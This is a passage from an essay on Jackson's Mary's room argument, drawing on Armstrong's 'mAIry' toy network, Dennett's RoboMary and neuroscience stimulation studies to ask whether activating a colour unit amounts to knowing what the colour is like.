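The work on imagery gives the best reason to expect some similarity between brains and neural networks. Features from AlexNet predicted the firing of human neurons well enough to reconstruct what people were looking at. Directions in a feature space therefore seem useful for describing both systems, though the two may compute these features differently.

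An important difference is that brains have many recurrent connections, which carry signals from later areas back to earlier ones. In the toy network, clamping N to 0.3 over a grey pixel left the green path at 0.5, and the alarm detected the conflict. Suppose N also sent a signal back that lowered the green path:

green path = max(0, G − N)

The green path would then fall to 0.2. The alarm's limit would rise from 0 to 1 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.6, which is above N, so the alarm would stay at 0. So a recurrent network can adjust the rest of its activity to fit a unit that someone has switched on. If this happened in the patient who saw blue-purple, the stimulated site may have needed earlier areas to produce the colour. In a standard transformer, a change at one layer affects only later layers until the model produces its next token.

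Researchers also have much less access to a brain than to an artificial network. In a network, they can read every activation, change one number, and rerun the same input with everything else unchanged. In a patient, they record at most a few hundred of more than 80 billion neurons and can never return the brain to exactly the same state. They don't know which cells a current activated, so they can't check whether the resulting activity resembled the pattern for a real colour.

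Finally, mAIry has never seen purple, whereas the people in these studies had nearly always met the concept before.

| Study | What became active | Had the person met it before? |
|---|---|---|
| Murphey and colleagues | A site that preferred blue-purple | Yes, the researchers had shown the colour to find the site's preference |
| Kreiman and colleagues | Neurons for particular pictures | Yes, just before imagining them |
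| Wadia and colleagues | Neurons for features of objects | Yes, earlier in the experiment |
| Cerf and colleagues | Neurons for particular people, places or things | Yes, they were already familiar |
| Patel and colleagues | An arbitrarily chosen neuron | Unknown, because the researchers didn't test what it represented |
| Amano and colleagues | A pattern for red | Yes, all had normal colour vision and saw red stripes in the scanner |

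Prior experience may affect which patterns of brain activity a person can produce, as well as what they report. To explain why some of their sessions failed, Patel and colleagues cite experiments in which monkeys controlled a computer through their brain activity. The monkeys easily learned to produce new patterns that combined the ways their neurons normally varied together. Patterns that didn't fit those ways were much harder to learn and probably needed longer training. A person who had never seen purple might therefore find its pattern easy to produce if it combined familiar activity for red and blue, but difficult if it required cells to fire together in a way they never had.

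## Would activating the unit give Mary what seeing the colour gives?

Suppose someone who has never seen purple produces the whole pattern of brain activity that a purple flower would cause. Most philosophers would expect this person to experience purple. As Alter notes in *Phenomenal Knowledge Without Experience*, even those who think experience isn't physical usually accept that, by a law of nature, it depends on brain activity. Philosophers disagree about whether the person could have worked out in advance what purple is like, and about what would follow if not.

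### What Mary learns

The philosopher Frank Jackson invented Mary in 1982 to argue against physicalism, the view that the world is entirely physical. Mary lives in a black-and-white room and learns all of physics, chemistry and neuroscience from black-and-white books and television. This includes every fact about what causes what in the brain. Then she leaves the room and sees something red. Jackson (1986), in *What Mary Didn't Know*, sets out the argument in three steps:

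1. Before she leaves, Mary knows every physical fact about other people.
2. She doesn't know every fact about them, because she learns something about them when she leaves.
3. Therefore, some facts about people aren't physical.

The argument is about other people's experiences because nobody expects Mary to know about her own experience of red before she has had one. When she sees her first tomato, her brain changes, and a physicalist can accept that she learns about this change. But Jackson thinks she also realises that other people's experiences of tomatoes had always had a feature she knew nothing about.

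He also denies that the argument depends on what Mary can imagine. If physicalism were true, she would know what red is like from her books and would have no need to imagine it. So showing that Mary could imagine red, or that mAIry could switch on its own node, would not by itself refute him. He doesn't think better logic would help her either, because after leaving the room she wouldn't say she could have worked it all out by reasoning harder. He calls his premises highly plausible but admits he can't prove them.

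Jackson argued that if physicalism is true, a complete physical account of the brain should be rich enough for Mary to work out what red is like. *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains his reasoning with a comparison to water. Someone could know that H₂O covers most of the planet without knowing that water does. But if they also knew that H₂O is the clear, almost tasteless liquid in lakes and oceans, they could work out that water covers most of the planet.

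### A surprise that mAIry can predict

Armstrong's reply, *mAIry's room*, starts with reward instead of colour, and argues that information about reward can't replace the reward itself. He imagines two artificial agents that receive the same observations. Each agent sees both its own reward and the other's, but treats the two numbers very differently. Each would give up everything it knows about the other's reward for a tiny increase in its own. Each would also refuse to learn the best possible way of earning reward if doing so meant receiving none from then on.

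The two numbers also affect learning differently. Armstrong uses temporal-difference learning, in which an agent estimates how much reward will follow from each situation and corrects the estimates when it gets more or less than it predicted. The correction extends to earlier situations but weakens with each step back. In simplified form:

change in the estimate from k steps back = η × λᵏ × (reward received − reward predicted)

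Suppose the step size η is 0.1, λ is 0.5, and the agent receives 10 more than it predicted. Its three most recent estimates rise by 1.0, 0.5 and 0.25. If the other agent receives 10 more than expected, the first agent's estimates don't change unless this is evidence about its own reward.

Armstrong thinks it would go too far to call this reward signal a felt experience, but he compares the sudden rewriting of the agent's estimates to the effect of extreme pleasure or pain on people. Even if the agent has a separate record that a large reward could be coming, its estimates will still change when the reward arrives. They would stay the same only if they already included that prediction, because the difference in brackets would then be zero.

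mAIry is in the same position with purple. It can write down that a purple flower will raise N to 0.3 and change the weight between N and S by 0.03, but writing this down changes neither. Armstrong gives the story two endings. If mAIry has already activated the node and made the weight changes, the flower tells it nothing new and there is no "wow". If it hasn't, the node becomes active for the first time and the changes spread through the network. mAIry could predict this perfectly, but could neither bring it about in the room nor prevent it outside.

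Armstrong concludes that such events are real mental experiences and differ from pure information, but are entirely physical. mAIry's surprise would count against physicalism only if we were willing to say that mAIry isn't physical.

This is a good reason not to treat Mary's exclamation as evidence against physicalism, because we would expect something similar from a purely physical system. But the reply doesn't fully answer Jackson, who already accepts that Mary's brain changes and that she learns about the change. Armstrong would also have to show that she learns nothing about other people. It is plausible that mAIry learns nothing about other networks, since it had already calculated what their purple nodes do, and the flower doesn't alter those calculations. A critic could still say that the calculations left out what purple is like for those networks, if it is like anything.

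### A mind that can't say what it has learned

Armstrong's post links to an earlier series by the blogger orthonormal, which begins with *Seeing Red* (2011). Orthonormal sets aside the question of whether qualia (the felt qualities of experience, such as what red is like) exist, and looks for a simple mind that would react as Mary does for a genuine reason, not because someone programmed the reaction.

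The series starts from the observation that things seem to feel beyond words when people are conscious of a result but not of most of the processing behind it. If Mary had never counted past 100 and one day counted 113 sheep, she wouldn't exclaim that this is what 113 looks like, because she counts consciously. If she tasted pineapple for the first time, she might exclaim at the taste, but not at what the pineapple does in her intestine, which she isn't aware of.

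orthonormal's model mind, Martha, is a network of concepts, memories and perceptual processes. The conscious part is the small region with connections to language. Martha can describe what happens there, but most of her colour vision lies outside it. She also has a learning detector. When the conscious part rearranges itself on a large scale, the detector traces the changes back to the new connection that started them and produces the thought "I just learned X".

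Martha grows up without seeing colour but knows all the facts about it, including how her own mind works. When she sees colour for the first time, her visual processes become active and rearrange her conscious colour concepts. The detector responds and searches for the cause, but it can search only the conscious part of her mind. It finds no new fact there, since Martha already knew that apples are red. So she thinks she has learned something about colours but can't say what.

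Even if Martha predicted that the detector would fail, it would still fail, because she can think about a model of her visual processes without activating the processes themselves. mAIry can likewise think about N without activating it.

Martha is entirely physical, so orthonormal argues that her reaction shows Mary's reaction can't prove physicalism false. The model explains why people might say they had learned something inexpressible, but it is less clear that it explains whether they would be right. A commenter on *Seeing Red* pointed out that nobody has to undergo nuclear fusion to know everything about it. Experience seems to be the only subject for which a full description isn't enough. Martha's detector could explain why it seems that way to her, but a critic can accept the whole model and still think she has learned a fact.

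### RoboMary

Armstrong and orthonormal expect Mary to be surprised unless she can change her own brain directly. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argues that her knowledge alone would prevent her surprise. In *Sweet Dreams* (2005), he notes that a few words can tell someone what to expect from a triangle, and asks why a few billion couldn't do the same for red. People find this hard to imagine, but he thinks their difficulty shows only that the task is hard, while Jackson's argument requires it to be impossible.

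Dennett earlier imagined someone trying to trick Mary with a blue banana. She notices at once that the banana is the wrong colour, because she knows how her brain should respond to yellow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia* gives a possible answer. If Mary works out that she is now seeing what people call blue, she can connect everything she knew about blue with a new concept of how it looks. Her earlier knowledge would then have been incomplete, even though she recognised the trick.

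Dennett tries to show in detail how Mary could succeed by imagining RoboMary, a robot with the standard hardware for colour vision but black-and-white cameras. RoboMary learns how other robots of its model encode a million shades, then writes software that colours its own camera images. When it looks at a ripe banana, the software looks up the usual code for ripe bananas and inserts it at the right pixels. RoboMary compares the registers that hold these codes with those of other robots and corrects any differences. When it gets its colour cameras, it notices nothing new and has to check that it is using them.

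This resembles setting the toy network's lowest units to 0.7, 0.1 and 0.8 while the pixel is grey. Dennett adds a lock that limits RoboMary's colour registers to shades of grey, whether she is seeing or imagining, to answer the obvious objection that she has simply had the experience early.

Locked RoboMary uses spare memory to build a model of itself without the lock. It looks at a tomato, which appears grey, and records its total reaction as state A. It then works out state B, the total reaction of the unlocked model, which processes the tomato as red. It notes every difference between the two states and adjusts itself into state B. Its registers have never held a colour, but the rest of the system is as it would be if they had.

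In Armstrong's terms, Locked RoboMary makes the marker for the weight changes true while the purple node stays off. In the toy network, this would mean changing the weight between N and S from 10 to 10.03 by hand and leaving N at 0. Dennett compares Locked RoboMary with Swamp Mary. Just before Swamp Mary's release, a bolt of lightning happens to rearrange her brain into the state that seeing a red rose would have left. Her first rose is then nothing new to her, although she has never seen or imagined red.

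Alter objects that RoboMary cheats, because Jackson's argument concerns what Mary can deduce from the physical facts. RoboMary deduces what state B is, but then has to put itself into that state. Alter compares two ways of learning that the angles of a trapezoid add up to 360 degrees. You could prove it from Euclid's axioms, or a future neuroscientist could give you a device that puts your brain into the state of someone who knows the answer, but works only while you think about the axioms. Both ways give you the same knowledge and involve the axioms, but only the proof is a deduction.

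Alter and Sven Walter raised this objection when Dennett's paper was still a draft. Dennett replied that it relied on an "improbable and extravagant distinction" between deduction and other ways of using knowledge to enlighten oneself. Alter thinks the distinction is clear and that every version of the story faces the same dilemma. If state B contains the information about what red is like, then RoboMary didn't get that information by deduction. If it doesn't, it is hard to see how being in state B could help.

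Robinson (2016), in *Dennett's denial of Mary's ignorance*, argues that Dennett credits Mary with knowledge of her current brain state that she doesn't have. This objection is weaker against mAIry, because Armstrong lets it identify the node within itself. Beaton (2005), in *What RoboDennett still doesn't know*, traces the flaw in Dennett's argument to functionalism, the view that mental states are defined by what they do. Beaton thinks the issue depends on whether Dennett is right that there is no fact of the matter about what subjective experience consists in.

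Functionalism also creates a difficulty for the RoboMary story. On that view, running the right processes is enough for experience, so the unlocked model in RoboMary's memory may itself see red if RoboMary runs it in full. RoboMary would then have avoided seeing red only by having a copy see it.

### Working it out or switching it on

Dennett imagines that Mary, after daydreaming for hours in her room, stumbles on what red looks like. She checks it against everything she knows, and when someone shows her three coloured circles, she immediately picks out the red one. One could say that Jackson was wrong, because Mary figured out what red is like without seeing anything red. Or one could say that he was right, because imagining red is a way of experiencing it, and she didn't know what it was like until then. Dennett argues that if the second answer is always available, nothing will ever count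 as knowing what red is like without also counting as an experience of red. The dispute would then be a fairly trivial one about definitions.

But someone could also gain the knowledge without either deducing it or having the experience. Alter accepts that this is possible. For instance, surgeons could give a person who has never seen red the brain structures of someone who has. He thinks Swamp Mary and RoboMary would know what red is like too, and calls their knowledge unearned. Jackson's argument survives this, because it requires only that Mary can't get the knowledge by reasoning from physical facts. A mAIry that is still learning has similar options:

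| What mAIry does | N becomes active | Later weights change | Deduction alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculates what the flower would do | No | No | Yes |
| Sets its lowest units to the flower's values | Yes | Yes | No |
| Writes in the weight changes only | No | Yes | No |
| Sees the flower | Yes | Yes | No |

We can test whether a method is pure deduction by giving the same facts to a reasoner with different hardware. If what purple is like followed from the physical facts by reasoning alone, the hardware shouldn't matter, provided the reasoner could follow the reasoning. A network without colour channels could do all of mAIry's calculations and get the same results, but it would have no N to switch on. Knut Nordby, a colour-vision scientist whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions as a real-life case, saw no colours. He learned the facts by studying colour vision, but he didn't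 have a visual system that he could put into the right state.

Switching on the node therefore doesn't count as deduction, and Alter's objection to Dennett succeeds. Whether mAIry has had the experience by another route depends on what it switches on. Setting the lowest units reproduces the state the flower would cause, so anyone who thinks the flower would give mAIry an experience should say this does too. Setting N alone leaves the green path unchanged, and nobody knows whether such a mismatched state would be like seeing purple. Writing in only the weight changes gives mAIry the after-effects of an experience it never had.

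None of this shows that physicalism is false. A physicalist can agree that Mary can't work out what red is like by reasoning, but still deny that she is missing a non-physical fact.

### What kind of knowledge is it?

One defence of that position, from Ismael and Rovelli's *A response to Mary* (2025), is that if everything is physical, knowledge must be a physical state of the person who knows. If Mary knows whether Robert is in China or India, something in her brain has to differ between the two cases. Before her release, she is in a state that amounts to knowing what happens in other people's brains when they see red. Seeing red puts her in a state that amounts to knowing what red looks like, and that state may well be different from any that study can produce. Similarly, a computer can tell whether other computers are broken without being broken itself.

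Ismael and Rovelli illustrate this with small robots that move around a room with one special spot. When a robot reaches the spot, its light bulb comes on and stays on. Each robot's memory holds the positions of all the robots and the state of every bulb. Ismael and Rovelli say that a robot knows a fact if the fact is in its memory, and knows what the spot is like if its own bulb is on. A robot can therefore know every relevant fact and still not know what the spot is like, although everything in the room is physical.

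On this view, Jackson's first premise is true only of knowledge Mary could get from textbooks. She lacks one physical state of knowledge, and physicalism implies that such states exist. The reply works as a defence, which is all Ismael and Rovelli intend. But the robots' two kinds of knowledge are separate by definition, and a light bulb isn't much like knowledge. The bulb also isn't about anyone else, whereas Jackson thinks Mary learns about other people. Ismael and Rovelli hold that the kind of knowledge Mary lacks is only about oneself, so they have to reject Jackson's claim or explain it another way.

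The philosophers David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow proposed that Mary gains abilities instead of facts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lewis held that knowing what an experience is like is the ability to remember, imagine and recognise it. On this view, Mary's books left out no facts but didn't give her these abilities, just as a complete book on swimming doesn't enable its reader to swim. Lewis argued that the only alternative is that Mary gains a special kind of information incompatible with physicalism, and that abilities explain everything such information would explain.

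Nemirow's version, which equates knowing what an experience is like with knowing how to imagine having it, has a strange consequence for mAIry. If setting its own units counts as imagining, a mAIry that knows how to set them to the flower's values already knows what purple is like, even if it never sets them. The philosopher Earl Conee objected with a similar case. A woman has seen burgundy and fire red but not cherry red, and she is very good at picturing shades between two others. Once she learns that cherry red lies midway between the two she has seen, she is able to imagine it, but Conee says that she doesn't know what it is like until she actually imagines it.

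Knowing what a colour is like may not require the ability to imagine it either. Someone who can't picture colours at all would presumably still know what green is like while looking at something green. People with aphantasia may be real examples.

Jackson has another objection. Suppose that after seeing her first tomato, Mary remembers a lecture on scepticism about other minds and starts to doubt that she knows what other people experience, then decides that she does. Her abilities stay the same throughout, so she must have been wondering about a fact. She does seem to have been, but the fact could be whether other people are in the same state as she is, which a physicalist can accept as a physical fact. Coleman (2009), in *Why the Ability Hypothesis is best forgotten*, argues that Mary can acquire the abilities only by first learning what red is like. If so, we can't tell from the abilities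 whether that new knowledge includes a new fact.

Many physicalists accept that Mary gains factual knowledge, but say it concerns a fact she already knew in another form. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this with an absent-minded American historian who learns that today is the Fourth of July. The historian already knew all about the date but hadn't connected it with "today". Mary likewise knew all about the brain state for red and can now also think of it as "this". mAIry shows how a physical system could have two ways of representing the same thing. Its note that N will reach 0.3 is in a different part of the network from the activation itself, and nothing guarantees a connection between them.

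The philosopher David Chalmers replies that the new concept has to explain what Mary has gained, and that any concept that does this might include something non-physical. With enough physical facts, one can work out that water is H₂O, so physicalists who think Mary can't do the same for red also have to explain why. They usually answer that a person can form the concept of how red looks only by having the experience. This seems too strict given Swamp Mary, but they could instead say that the concept requires a brain state that reasoning alone doesn't produce.

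### The complaint that something is missing

Dualists, who think that some facts about the mind aren't physical, accept Jackson's premises and conclusion. They think Mary's books leave out what red is like and that, if mAIry experiences anything, its calculations would leave out what purple is like. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related explanatory argument, in which dualists argue that physical accounts explain how things are arranged and what they do, but that this isn't enough to explain experience.

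We can list all the toy network's weights and activations, and explain why it prints "purple" and why a weight grows by 0.03. But we can't tell from the list whether N's activation is like anything for the network, or why it would be like seeing purple instead of green. Alter makes the same point about Swamp Mary. If the original Mary studied Swamp Mary on black-and-white television, she could describe the changes in Swamp Mary's brain, but couldn't tell what the colour Swamp Mary now knows looks like.

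A dualist can accept everything Armstrong describes. mAIry might be a physical machine whose activity produces non-physical experiences by a law of nature, or it might have no experiences at all. The "wow" would occur in either case. Armstrong has shown that the reaction doesn't require anything non-physical, but hasn't shown that experience is only the activation and the weight changes.

Dennett thinks nothing is missing. People can recognise colours, compare them and react to them in many ways, without any insight into how they do it. In his view, these abilities lead people to believe, falsely, that experience has some further, inner quality. His opponents find this impossible to believe, and he replies that their conviction isn't an argument.

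Paul Churchland objected that Jackson's argument against physicalism would refute dualism too, because Mary would still learn something when she left the room even if a dualist had lectured her about non-physical qualities over black-and-white television. Jackson had a good answer, which was that physicalism implies such lectures could in principle teach Mary everything, but dualism doesn't.

Mary's "wow" is harder to explain. If events in her brain fully explain her words, a non-physical experience contributes nothing to them. Jackson originally accepted this, holding that physical events cause experiences but experiences have no physical effects. Mary would then say that red is beyond description even if she experienced nothing, and philosophers who experienced nothing would write the same books about qualia. Chalmers calls this the paradox of phenomenal judgement. Other dualists believe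 that experience does affect the brain, but then some physical events would lack a sufficient physical cause. *Seeing Red* notes that few modern philosophers expect to find the laws of physics broken in the brain.

A third position, Russellian monism, avoids this choice. It holds that physics describes only how things relate to one another and behave, and that their inner nature is experience or something that gives rise to experience. Mary's books would leave out that inner nature. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether this counts as physicalism.

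Jackson gave up his argument in the late 1990s. He came to think that having an experience means representing the world as being a certain way, which leaves no extra quality for Mary to discover. He now agrees with Lewis and Nemirow that she gains only abilities.

mAIry couldn't settle the matter by telling us what happened when it switched on its node. Armstrong's account predicts its surprise, or lack of surprise, from its activations and weights alone. A dualist would predict the same report, so hearing it would give neither side a reason to change its mind.
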